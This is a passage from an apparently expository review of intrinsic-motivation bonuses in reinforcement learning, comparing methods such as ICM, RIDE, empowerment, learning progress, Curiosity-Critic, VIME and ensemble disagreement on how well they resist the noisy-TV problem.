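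According to *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), only the inverse model's error trains the encoder. If only the forward model's error trained it, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same features, a failure known as collapse.

Background noise, like the leaves, doesn't help to identify the action, so the features should leave it out. Pathak and colleagues tested this in the Doom maze by starting the agent 270 steps from the vest and replacing 40% of its view with white noise. Agents with ICM still achieved a perfect score. Agents whose forward model predicted pixels did much worse, although they had found the vest without the noise.

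But the noise filled the same part of the view wherever the agent went, so the agent couldn't settle in a noisy place. The test shows that the features filter out enough noise to keep the rest of the bonus useful, but not that an agent would walk away from a television. The features also helped when there was no noise. When agents started 350 steps from the vest, ICM agents achieved a perfect score in two-thirds of the runs, while the pixel-predicting agents never succeeded.

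A television with a remote control gets through the filter, because a new picture is evidence that the agent pressed the button. The inverse model receives only the features of the two moments, so the encoder learns to give different pictures different features. The forward model then has to predict the features of a randomly drawn picture, and its error persists, as with the coin-flip pixel. (An encoder given several frames at once could record only that the picture has changed, which is easy to predict, but nothing in the training favours this.) This persistent error is probably why the TV in the maze of Burda and colleagues slowed down agents with inverse-dynamics features.

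### What the features can miss

Pathak and colleagues want the features to include things that affect the agent, but they train the features only to identify the agent's last action. An approaching car doesn't show whether the robot rolled forward or stood still, so training does little to make the encoder record it. A parked car in the robot's path is an exception, because it explains why rolling forward left the robot where it was. So is an approaching car once the robot has learned to stop for traffic, because the car then helps predict that the robot will stop. But a robot that hasn't learned this yet would benefit most from curiosity about cars.

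The features can even miss things the agent does control. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) call this over-abstraction in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, and show that it can happen even if every episode starts in the same state. For example, two rooms might differ only in the colour of their wallpaper. A left turn shifts the view the same way in both, so the inverse model can identify the turn without using the colour. If the encoder drops the colour, the second room has the same features as the first, and exploring it earns the agent almost no bonus.

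Delayed effects can disappear in the same way. If the agent plants a seed and a plant appears 20 steps later, the plant's appearance can't be used to infer the action the agent took just before it. Inverse-dynamics features collapsed in Hou and colleagues' MountainCar test.

### RIDE: a bonus for making a difference

Raileanu and Rocktäschel kept the features of ICM but stopped rewarding prediction error. A forward model that improves leaves the agent with less and less bonus, which they saw as a weakness in mazes that change with every episode. RIDE instead rewards the size of the change in the features:

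bonus = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √N(sₜ₊₁)

Here N is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode.

The division limits the shuttling that agents learned without it, but doesn't rule it out. In the earlier example, opening or closing the door changes the features by 5, while entering a new cell changes them by 1. On the nth visit to either state of the door, the bonus is 5/√n, which falls to 1 when n reaches 25. So for nearly 50 steps, the agent earns more by opening and closing the door than by entering new cells. Dividing by N instead of its square root would cut this to about eight steps.

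In practice, the bonus directed agents well. After training in mazes of seven rooms, RIDE agents received an average bonus of 0.049 for opening a door and 0.018 for moving forward, while ICM agents received nearly equal bonuses for the two actions (0.0055 and 0.0056). Raileanu and Rocktäschel also trained agents without task reward in mazes of ten rooms. When each episode had a new maze, RIDE agents explored all ten rooms, while count-based, RND and ICM agents got only as far as the fourth, third and second rooms, respectively. When the maze stayed the same, the gap was much smaller. RIDE agents reached the tenth room, count-based and RND agents the ninth, and ICM agents the sixth.

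Raileanu and Rocktäschel say that RIDE withstands the noisy-TV problem because its features aren't trained to encode what the agent cannot influence. That argument doesn't fit their test, where the agent's action changed the ball's colour. Dividing the bonus by √N may explain the result better. Objects in MiniGrid come in only six colours, so an agent that keeps changing the ball soon returns to states it has already visited, and N rises. With thousands of possible pictures, N would stay at 1 and the agent would collect the full bonus for every change.

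The method also rewards large changes that the designer doesn't want. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested it in a grid where touching a moving obstacle cost the agent 1 point and ended the episode. They expected chasing the obstacles to bring a large bonus, but the agents learned to avoid them. The penalty was part of the task reward, so this result gives little reason to expect agents to avoid harmful changes where no such penalty exists.

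They also kept the reward from training the networks that produce the features. Otherwise, training could have raised the bonus by moving the features of successive states further apart, without changing the agent's behavior.

### Counting where the agent has been

*Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses an inverse model to find the agent on the screen. Contingency awareness means knowing which parts of the world depend on one's own actions. In Freeway, for example, the player controls a chicken but not the cars, so the chicken is the part of the picture that shows which action the player took.

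Their model divides the picture into a grid of 9 by 9 cells. The model predicts the last action from each cell, and a separate network gives each cell a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the final prediction is the weighted average of the cells' predictions. Training shifts weight towards cells that help identify the action, and the cell with the most weight is used as the agent's location. Some actions have no visible effect, such as those taken during a jump in Montezuma's Revenge, so training also discourages the model from putting all the weight on one cell.

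The bonus is 1/√N, as in ordinary counting, but N counts visits to a combination of location, type of scene and points scored so far in the episode. Choi and colleagues sort whole images into types of scene because many rooms in Montezuma's Revenge share the same screen locations. They include the score because the agent may need to act differently in a familiar room. Picking up the key in the first room earns 100 points, so every location in the room then counts as new, and the agent has a reason to go back to the doors.

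With this bonus, agents reached an average of 6,635 points in Montezuma's Revenge within 100 million steps, compared with 13 for the same learning algorithm without it. Agents that read the true locations from the game's memory did no better, at 6,600. The estimated location was typically one or two cells off, which evidently did little harm in this game. In Private Eye, where many rooms look alike, agents scored 5,316 with the estimated locations and 24,296 with the true ones.

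Counting locations limits the bonus an agent can get from watching a television. If the agent had a remote control, the model might shift its weight to the screen, but the grid has only 81 cells, and their counts would rise whatever the screen showed. The other two parts of the count are easier to exploit. A large screen might make familiar rooms look like new types of scene, and an agent that can score points repeatedly could make a whole room count as new each time it scored.

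### Separating out what the agent cannot influence

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, define uncontrollable state precisely. They split the state into x and e, and call x exogenous if

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) × P(e′ | e, x, a)

where a is the action and a prime marks the next value. The next x depends only on the current x, while the next e may depend on everything. Weather is exogenous by this definition even if it makes the robot fall.

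Dietterich and colleagues' method subtracts part of the task reward and involves no bonus. In one test, an agent set a parameter of a mobile phone network and lost reward when customers had too little bandwidth. The reward varied mostly with how many people were using their phones, so the agent needed many trials to see whether its own choices had helped. If the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on x and a part that depends on the rest, removing the x part doesn't change which policies are best. Dietterich and colleagues estimated the x part from data and subtracted it. In a simulator built from five days of records, agents trained on the remaining reward finished learning in 165 steps, and agents trained on the full reward needed about 90 more. All the agents still saw the whole state, including the demand on the network.

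This kind of subtraction would not solve the noisy-TV problem. The bonus from a screen in one room depends on the picture, which is exogenous, but also on whether the agent is there to see it, so the method would keep that bonus. The method could remove the bonus from noise the agent observes everywhere, but such noise doesn't draw the agent to any particular place.

Efroni and colleagues try to keep such noise out of the learned states altogether. They require the exogenous part to have no effect on the rest, which excludes ice and traffic. In their example, an agent walks beside a pond, and its camera also records ducks, ripples and changes in the light. With 20 positions on the path and 1,000 arrangements of ducks, a method that treats every combination as a separate state has 20,000 states to explore instead of 20.

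The algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination, learns to predict from an observation the whole sequence of actions that led to it. At each time step, it extends every sequence it has kept by each possible action, runs randomly chosen extended sequences, and trains a classifier on the results. Sequences such as "forward, back" and "back, forward" end at the same spot, and observing the ducks doesn't help identify which one the agent followed. The classifier therefore gives the two nearly equal probabilities, and the algorithm discards one. It ends up with one sequence for each position the agent can reach.

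Efroni and colleagues prove that the amount of data this requires depends on the number of positions, not the number of duck arrangements. Whole sequences can also capture delayed effects, such as a plant growing from a seed the agent sowed 20 steps earlier. But the proof assumes that the agent's part of the world responds almost deterministically to its actions, and a button that selects a random channel violates that assumption.

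Even whole sequences can mislead if the agent's choices depend on its surroundings. If a robot puts up a cover when it rains, rain is a good predictor of the robot's action, even though the robot has no influence on the rain. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) identifies this weakness in methods that predict actions from later observations, and proposes choosing actions at random, independently of anything that might affect both the action and the observation. Rain would then no longer predict whether the cover goes up.

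### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a different measure in 2005, which ignores both novelty and prediction error. Empowerment is the amount of influence an agent could have over what it later observes. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings, in other words the maximum mutual information between them:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

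H(S′) is the entropy of the later observation, and H(S′ | A) is the entropy that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state s. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

Suppose the agent must press one of two buttons, and each always shows a different picture. If it presses each half the time, the entropy of the picture is 1 bit. Knowing the button removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. This is the most the agent can achieve, because the mutual information can't exceed the number of steps times log₂ of the number of actions, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes. Now suppose both buttons show one of the two pictures at random. The entropy of the picture is still 1 bit, but knowing the button removes none of the uncertainty,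 so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0.

Empowerment therefore gives an agent no reason to watch a screen that flickers by itself. It also reflects hazards that the agent doesn't control. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out that empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same next state, which is roughly true for a robot pinned under a lorry.

A remote control with a single random button gives the agent more empowerment than the example suggests, because the agent can also choose not to press it. Suppose the picture stays the same if the agent waits, and a press draws one of ten pictures at random. A new picture shows that the agent pressed the button, and the empowerment is about 0.76 bits. If the remote has ten buttons that each reliably select a different channel, the empowerment is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. An empowerment bonus rewards the agent for controlling a television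 even if the picture affects nothing else.

The agent doesn't have to use this control, since empowerment measures only what its actions could do. The value also doesn't fall with familiarity. The ten-button remote is still worth 3.3 bits on the thousandth visit, so an agent rewarded only for empowerment could stay beside it and never explore the next room. Computing the value also requires a model of what each action does, which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings doesn't yet have.

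A designer can change what counts as influence. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines empowerment over a sensor that picks out the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. If the sensor covers the robot's position but not the screen, the remote adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. But to choose such a sensor, the designer has to know in advance which parts of the environment matter.

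## Rewarding learning progress instead of surprise

Bonuses for empowerment and for surprise can both keep an agent watching the same television forever. A bonus for learning progress, which is the fall in a model's prediction error as it trains, eventually runs out because the model can't keep improving its predictions of familiar channels or random images.

### Paying for the fall in error

Let L be the model's average prediction error in some situation, over all the outcomes that could follow. Then

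learning progress = L before training − L after training

If any rise in error counts as negative progress, total progress is the error at the start minus the error at the end. In the earlier corridor example, the model's squared error was 0.9ⁿ after n visits. Each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the first visit gives a bonus of 0.1, the fifteenth gives about 0.023, and the total can never exceed 1. For the coin-flip pixel, a model that starts by predicting 0 has an average error of 0.5, which falls to 0.25 as the prediction approaches 0.5. The pixel therefore yields a total bonus of 0.25 over the agent's whole life, whereas a prediction-error bonus gives that much at every step.

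An agent has to estimate L because it sees single outcomes rather than averages. In his second 1991 paper, Schmidhuber added a confidence module, which learns to predict how wrong the world model will be. Both modules train after each observation, and the bonus is the resulting change in the predicted error, which can be positive or negative. When the agent watches static, the predicted error fluctuates around a constant level, so positive and negative bonuses cancel. Where the model can already predict its surroundings, the predicted error stays near zero.

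He tested the system in a world of 100 states where some reactions were random and others were deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. He did not compare the system with an agent rewarded for prediction error.

### Compression progress

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) restated the idea in terms of data compression. The agent stores everything it has observed and done, and a compressor searches this history for regularities that allow a shorter description. Each time the compressor improves, the agent receives a bonus equal to the number of bits saved.

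Suppose the agent has 1,000 recordings of falling balls, each taking 50 bits. The compressor then finds a law of motion that takes 200 bits to write down and shortens each recording to 10 bits. The agent is rewarded with 40,000 − 200 = 39,800 bits, mostly for compressing old data. A reward for learning progress on only the latest observation would leave out the savings on older recordings.

When an agent sits in the dark, the compressor soon can't shorten the agent's history any further. Schmidhuber therefore considers darkness as boring as white noise, which the compressor can't shorten at all.

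### Robots, simulated worlds and people

In 2007, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner presented Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a system that pushes a robot towards the situations where its learning progress is greatest. A robot almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so to measure its progress, a designer has to group similar situations into regions and compare recent errors in each region with earlier ones.

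Comparing errors within a region can show progress where there is none. If a region contains both the coin-flip pixel and a blank wall, an agent that watches the pixel for a while and then turns to the wall sees its error fall from 0.25 to 0 without learning anything. Turning back raises the error again, so the agent gains nothing overall if rises count as negative progress. If the designer ignores rises, the agent can earn 0.25 on every round trip.

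In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) gave an agent a learning-progress bonus called γ-Progress. In a simulated 3D world, the agent watched other agents that imitated the behaviour of real ones. The bonus directed the agent's attention to behaviour that was complex but learnable, and its world model was significantly better than those of agents with RND or a bonus for disagreement between models.

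Results on ordinary control tasks are more mixed. McCaffrey, Alonso and Mondragón (2025), in *Predictive Improvement through Latent Space Optimisation*, rewarded an agent for getting better at predicting inverse-dynamics features. The agent scored best in six of 12 standard tasks. They then added five random numbers to the observations in the other six tasks, and it scored best in three. The random numbers were present everywhere, so this did not test the noisy-TV problem.

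*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) studied whether people track their own progress. The researchers analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In three families, the answer depended on the monster's appearance, with rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, it was random. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families and that they would be tested. They let the other 186 choose however they liked. Each player made 250 choices.

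The players who expected a test chose the random family 36.9% of the time, more often than any other family, while the other players chose it 23.4% of the time. Wanting to learn evidently doesn't keep people from choosing noise, although the players who expected a test still learned slightly more on average.

Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices using the recent success rate in each family and the change in that rate. The two measures together predicted choices better than either alone for more than 70% of the players in each group. Among players who mainly followed progress, 64.3% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35.0% of those who mainly sought low success rates. This comparison doesn't show that following progress caused the better results, because nobody assigned the players to these strategies and people who learn quickly also have more progress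 to follow.

*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, used a different task and also found that people were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more progress there. Perceptual novelty affected where they went next.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Citing the work of Ten and colleagues, Hou and colleagues developed Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM) for agents that see images. The agent has a forward model and a second network, the error model. The algorithm works as follows:

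1. The agent takes action a after observation o and sees what follows. It computes ε, the logarithm of the forward model's mean squared error.
2. It stores the transition in one memory and the error in another, which has a fixed size.
3. It receives the bonus g(o, a) − ε, where g(o, a) is the error model's estimate of the average error that the previous version of the forward model would have made here. Until the memory of errors is full, the bonus is zero.
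4. Every N steps, the forward model trains on the stored transitions and the error model on the stored errors.

When the agent watches static, the old and new versions of the forward model are equally wrong on average, so the bonus fluctuates around zero. In familiar surroundings, the bonus stays near zero once the forward model stops improving. But because the bonus uses the logarithm of the error, a fall from 0.001 to 0.0009 gives the same bonus as a fall from 1 to 0.9. In the corridor, where every visit removes a tenth of the error, the agent would receive about 0.105 per visit forever. A real network's error eventually levels off, which ends the bonus, but this can happen long after further improvement has stopped mattering.

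### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues relate their bonus to information gain, which measures how much new data changes the agent's beliefs about the right settings for its model. They prove that

bonus ≥ information gain / c

where c is a positive constant. They also prove that the bonus is zero when the information gain is zero and, under an extra condition, that the reverse holds. From this they conclude that the bonus is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, so that a larger bonus means the agent has learned more.

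The conclusion doesn't follow, and a small example contradicts it. Suppose the model has only two possible settings, and let c be 1. The bonus in the theorem is then the log-likelihood of the new data under the better setting, minus the average log-likelihood under the agent's prior beliefs. An agent already 99% sure of the right setting can gain at most 0.01 units of information, but if the wrong setting fits the data worse by 1,000 units of log-likelihood, the bonus is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. An agent that thought both settings equally likely, and sees data that favour one by 4 units, gains 0.60 units of information but receives a bonus of only 0.5 × 4 = 2.

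The inequality guarantees that a small bonus means little information. The theorem doesn't rule out exploitation, in which an agent collects a large bonus while learning little.

The theorem also concerns a different bonus from the one the algorithm computes. The theorem's bonus compares errors across all the settings the agent considers possible and can't be negative, whereas the algorithm's bonus averages the past errors of a single network and is often negative. Hou and colleagues offer a second proof, that the error model is necessary, but their counterexample needs a setting that fits the data better than the one the agent has chosen. No such setting exists if the agent chooses the best-fitting one, as they say it does in practice. The case for LPM therefore depends on its experiments.

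### How LPM performed

On noisy MNIST, where a network has to predict either a copied digit or a random one, LPM's bonus vanished for both kinds of digit after about 150 training steps. The bonus for aleatoric mapping agents, which subtract an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps to vanish and differed between the two kinds until then.

In MountainCar, the action that produces random observations reduced LPM's coverage of the state space from 76.5% to 67.0%. Coverage fell from 91.2% to 61.0% with an ensemble method, which rewards disagreement between several models, and from 90.9% to 12.8% with inverse-dynamics features.

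Adding noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but without noise, LPM had lower coverage than four of the six other bonuses. With noise, LPM led the ensemble by six percentage points. That lead could easily be luck, since each had only five runs, with standard deviations of 14.6 points for LPM and 5.0 for the ensemble.

In the 3D maze, which has 2,176 places to visit, LPM's advantage appeared when there was noise. According to the chart's caption, it reached 1,434.0 places with the flickering wall and 1,340.0 with the action that brings up photographs. The text and the caption disagree about the version without noise. According to the text, LPM covered the most ground in all three versions, but according to the caption, an episodic bonus based on distance in time did best without noise, with 1,276.1 places. The caption is probably right, because LPM's reported average of 1,347.6 over the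 three versions leaves about 1,268.8 for the version without noise. The gap of about seven places is negligible.

Hou and colleagues also tested three Atari games, each with and without noise in the form of an action that replaced the screen with a photograph. LPM scored highest in four of the six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The bonus that scored highest in ordinary Space Invaders fell to zero when the researchers added noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began earning substantial task reward within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

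### Curiosity-Critic

Training on one observation can improve or worsen predictions about others, but most bonuses are computed only on the latest one. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) therefore starts with a bonus that sums the drop in prediction error over every transition the agent has visited. Computing it directly would require running the model on the entire history after every training step.

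Most of this work turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the agent visits a transition at step 5, and training ends after step 8. Let e₅ be the model's error on that transition at the time of the visit, e₆ the error after one more round of training, and so on. Over the whole run, the transition contributes

(e₅ − e₆) + (e₆ − e₇) + (e₇ − e₈) + (e₈ − e₉) = e₅ − e₉

Everything in the middle cancels, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum. The same happens for every other visit, so without discounting, the agent would collect the same total if each step paid

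bonus = error now − error at the end of training

The agent can't know its final error in advance, so a small network called the critic estimates it. The critic trains on the error that remains just after the world model has trained on a transition. For the coin-flip pixel, the world model's error and the critic's estimate both settle at about 0.25, so the bonus disappears. If the critic's estimate is too low, the bonus stays high and the agent keeps returning, which gives the critic more examples to learn from.

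Bhaskara and Wang point out that two older bonuses are special cases of theirs. Setting the final error to zero gives a prediction-error bonus, and replacing it with the error after a single training step gives one-step learning progress. Their own bonus rewards what remains to be learned, so it's highest when the agent first arrives somewhere new.

The test used a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. Agents started on the right, noisy side of the border and took 35,000 steps, in five runs per method.

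| Bonus | Share of last 5,000 steps in the learnable half | Final error there |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| Oracle that knows the true noise level | 95.3% | 1.74 |
| RND on the agent's position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| None (random moves) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| Prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |

Agents with visit counts spent more of their late steps in the learnable half than randomly moving agents did, but their models were far worse. Time spent there is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent has learned.

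The test is very small. The grid has no walls, and the agent looks only one move ahead. Bhaskara and Wang did not compare their method with ensembles. The critic's task is also easy, because its input includes the column number, which shows whether a cell is noisy. Its estimate came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400. In a blog post about the method, Bhaskara calls the grid "deliberately a toy". Nobody has yet shown how well a critic can estimate noise from camera images.

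One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to the variability of a single-sample estimate. The estimate is also biased. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for the coin-flip pixel, the pixel shows 1, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way, to 0.55. The squared error on that observation falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. If the pixel shows 0, the prediction moves to 0.45 and the error falls by the same amount. The agent gets a bonus of 0.0475 either way, and it can keep earning bonuses this way forever, even though one flip doesn't help it predict the next.

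For a model this simple, one-step progress is always 19% of the squared error, so it ranks places in the same order as a prediction-error bonus. The proportion is less regular in networks, which may be why the one-step agents still did much better than the prediction-error agents. LPM avoids this bias by calculating the current error before the model trains on the new observation.

### Hard things that look like noise

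Until a learner begins to improve on a difficult pattern, it gets the same reward from the pattern as from static. As Schmidhuber notes, the digits of π look random to any simple statistical learner, although a short program can produce them all. The pixel that lights up exactly when two others differ is a milder case. If a network needs 1,000 examples before its error on that pixel starts to fall, learning progress will be zero for the first 1,000 visits, and the agent will probably have left by then.

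Designers partly want agents to pass over things that are too hard for them at the time. In 1991, Schmidhuber wanted the system to learn easy things before hard ones, and McCaffrey and colleagues group transitions too complex to learn quickly with random ones. But an agent that gives up on something hard may have no reason to return to it once it can learn it.

LPM may even penalise the first visit to a new place. If the error model has trained only on familiar rooms, it will tend to predict a small error everywhere. The forward model's large error in a new room then makes the bonus negative until both networks have trained on data from that room. This didn't prevent exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, where LPM's bonus rose sharply after the agent entered a new area at around 20 million steps. The weakness remains theoretical, since none of these experiments included a pattern that takes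 a long time to start learning. LPM's modest coverage in MountainCar without noise would be consistent with it, but could have other explanations.

### Forgetting and relearning

Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train on something new, and an agent that relearns it makes progress again. Suppose a model can accurately predict only one of two rooms, A and B, at a time. Training on either room reduces its error there to 0 and raises its error in the other to 0.2. An agent that walks back and forth relearns a room on every visit. If the bonus measures progress only in the agent's current room, the agent receives 0.2 each time, and nothing is subtracted for the rise in error in the other room.

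Curiosity-Critic has the same weakness, although Bhaskara and Wang criticise earlier bonuses for doing nothing to protect what a model has learned. On each visit the error is 0.2 and the critic predicts that none of it will remain, so the agent receives a reward of 0.2. Even the exact sum over the whole history would give an average reward of 0.1 per step, because every visit adds another copy of the room to the history. Counting each distinct transition only once would reduce that average to zero. Bhaskara and Wang also set negative bonuses to zero, which removes any remaining penalty for forgetting.

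Neither they nor Hou and colleagues tested for or reported an agent that forgets and relearns to collect a bonus. LPM's forward model trains on a memory of past transitions, which should slow forgetting. The grid-world model trained on each observation once, as it arrived.

Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that an agent should explore more when its predictions get worse, because either the task has changed or the agent has begun to forget. If worsening counts as negative progress, the agent will avoid the places it needs to relearn. They therefore recommend rewarding the size of the change, whether predictions improve or worsen. As evidence they cite an experiment in which people made exploratory choices about 5% of the time in a stable task, 40% a few trials after it changed, and 5% again once they had adapted.

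If absolute changes are rewarded, the agent in the two rooms earns reward for forgetting as well as for relearning. Rewarding absolute changes can also bring back the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a player in the monster game compares the success rates in two halves of the last 15 guesses. For the random family, luck alone makes the two rates differ by about 20 percentage points on average. Absolute differences do not cancel over time as signed differences do, so the random family would always seem to offer progress. Schmidhuber's 1991 paper includes a variant that avoids this by training a network to predict the average change in the model's output and taking the absolute value only afterwards.

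## Rewarding only uncertainty that more data can reduce

A learning-progress bonus rewards an improvement after it has happened. A designer can instead try to estimate how much the agent can still learn. This means separating epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise. Some methods estimate the epistemic part directly, while others estimate the noise and remove it from the prediction error.

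### Information gain

Suppose an agent can toss either of two coins. It knows that one is fair. The other comes from a factory that makes two kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent thinks both kinds are equally likely. The agent therefore assigns heads a probability of 0.5 for either coin, so heads has a surprisal of 1 bit for both. But the agent can learn only from tossing the factory coin. If that coin lands heads once, the agent should be 90% sure that the coin favours heads, while tossing the fair coin doesn't change its beliefs.

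Information gain puts a number on this change in beliefs. Let θ stand for one possible description of how the environment works, p(θ) for its probability before the observation and p′(θ) for its probability afterwards. Then

information gain = Σ p′(θ) log₂[p′(θ)/p(θ)]

where the sum runs over every description the agent considers possible. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new beliefs from the old. For the factory coin, it is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. For the fair coin, it is zero.

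The agent can also calculate the expected gain before it tosses a coin:

expected information gain = H(outcome) − average of H(outcome | θ)

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the noise that would remain if the agent knew θ (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020, *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*). The expected gain from the first toss is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the factory coin and 1 − 1 = 0 for the fair coin. After one head, the expected gain from another toss of the factory coin falls to 0.21 bits. The total gain from all its tosses cannot average more than 1 bit, because the agent only has to decide between two equally likely kinds of coin.

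This limit holds only if the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. Suppose the factory coin is actually fair. Whenever heads overtakes tails in the count, or the reverse, the agent switches its belief about which kind of coin it has, and each switch counts as information gain. These switches become rarer but never stop. The same could happen to a neural network if no setting of its weights describes the environment exactly.

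### VIME

*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) applied information gain to neural networks. It keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each of the network's weights and treats the weights as independent, because an exact calculation would need a probability for every possible setting of the weights. After each transition, the algorithm calculates how these numbers would change to account for what the agent saw. The bonus is the KL divergence of the changed beliefs from the old ones. The network itself trains separately, at intervals, on stored transitions.

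Let σ be the standard deviation of one weight and g the slope of the model's error with respect to it. To compute the bonus, VIME takes a single step that moves the weight's mean by cσ²g, where c is a small constant. The move contributes

½c²σ²g²

to the bonus. At the coin-flip pixel from the earlier examples, the errors stay large, and so does g. But σ shrinks as data accumulates, and if it falls to a tenth of its former value, the same g yields a hundredth of the bonus.

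VIME then divides the result by a typical value from recent episodes, which partly undoes this fading. If every bonus falls tenfold, the divided bonuses soon return to their old level. A place that yields ten times the typical bonus will keep doing so even when there is very little left to learn. Noisy places could do this late in training, because g stays large there.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on control tasks with rare rewards, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley. Agents with VIME succeeded in most cases. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, and agents with a prediction-error bonus also did poorly. In a harder task, where a two-link swimming robot had to collect apples and avoid bombs, the robot learned coordinated movement with VIME before earning any reward. The tests show that information gain helps exploration,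 but they included no source of noise like a television, so they don't show whether VIME resists noise.

*Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's model of the weights with a more accurate one and found more efficient exploration on all three tasks it tried. VIME is slow, according to *VASE* (2019), because each bonus requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. VIME's original networks had only one or two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and they took short lists of numbers as input instead of images.

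### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a cheaper stand-in for a full set of beliefs. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models with different starting weights, each on its own random sample of the agent's experience. Their bonus is the variance of the predictions:

bonus = (1/k) Σ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where k is the number of models, fᵢ is the prediction of model i and f̄ is the average prediction. The observation that follows does not appear in the formula.

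Suppose three barely trained models predict 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for the coin-flip pixel. Their average is 0.5, so the bonus is (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01)/3 = 0.087. After many flips, they predict 0.50, 0.52 and 0.48, and the bonus is 0.0003. A prediction-error bonus would still be about 0.25.

The models converge because training on squared error pushes each of them towards the average outcome. If each model predicts the average of its own sample of n flips, these averages vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.25/n. For three models, the expected bonus is two-thirds of that, or about 0.17/n, so it takes about 600 flips to fall to 0.0003. On a screen of 64 by 64 such pixels, the bonus is 4,096 times as large and falls below 1 only after about 680 viewings. An agent therefore keeps watching more detailed noise for longer, even when the ensemble works as intended.

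On noisy MNIST, the test with handwritten digits, disagreement fell almost to zero for both the predictable and the random pairs. Pathak and colleagues also used a version of the maze with a television and remote control. Agents rewarded for disagreement did better there than agents with a prediction-error bonus, and about as well when there was no television. The disagreement agents also did better in Atari games with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

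Because the bonus does not depend on the next observation, the learning system can calculate how a small change in the action would change the bonus, and adjust the policy directly. Pathak and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm. After 700 interactions, about 67% of the robot's actions touched objects it had never seen, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. But the prediction-error policy learned by ordinary trial and error, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the training method.

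### Planning towards disagreement

Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, used models that predict probabilities instead of single values. Their method, MAX, estimates the expected information gain from an ensemble:

bonus = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

When three models give the pixel a 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 chance of lighting up, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropies of the three separate predictions average 0.72 bits, and the bonus is the difference, 0.28 bits. When the predictions are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.48, the bonus is below 0.001 bits.

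This formula also detects differences between models that the variance of their predictions misses. Suppose one model predicts that a pixel will be grey (0.5), and another predicts that it will be black (0) or white (1) with equal chance. Both have a mean prediction of 0.5, so the variance between them is zero. MAX still gives a bonus of 1 bit, because a single observation would show which model is right.

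But estimates of spread can also mislead. Shyam and colleagues warn that in an environment with almost no noise, an agent could waste effort getting all the models to agree on tiny variances. So in their continuous control tasks, they set the bonus's sensitivity to the predicted variances at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

MAX also trains a policy on imagined transitions drawn from the ensemble, so the agent can head for places where the models disagree before it has been there. An agent with an ordinary bonus has to come across something new before it can learn to return, and by then the novelty may have gone. In a chain of 50 states, where the direction of the two actions varied at random from state to state, the MAX agent tried every transition within about 15 episodes. Agents using two other exploration methods had tried 40% after 60 episodes. When the researchers turned one end of the chain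 into a source of noise, the MAX agent still explored the chain, but more slowly.

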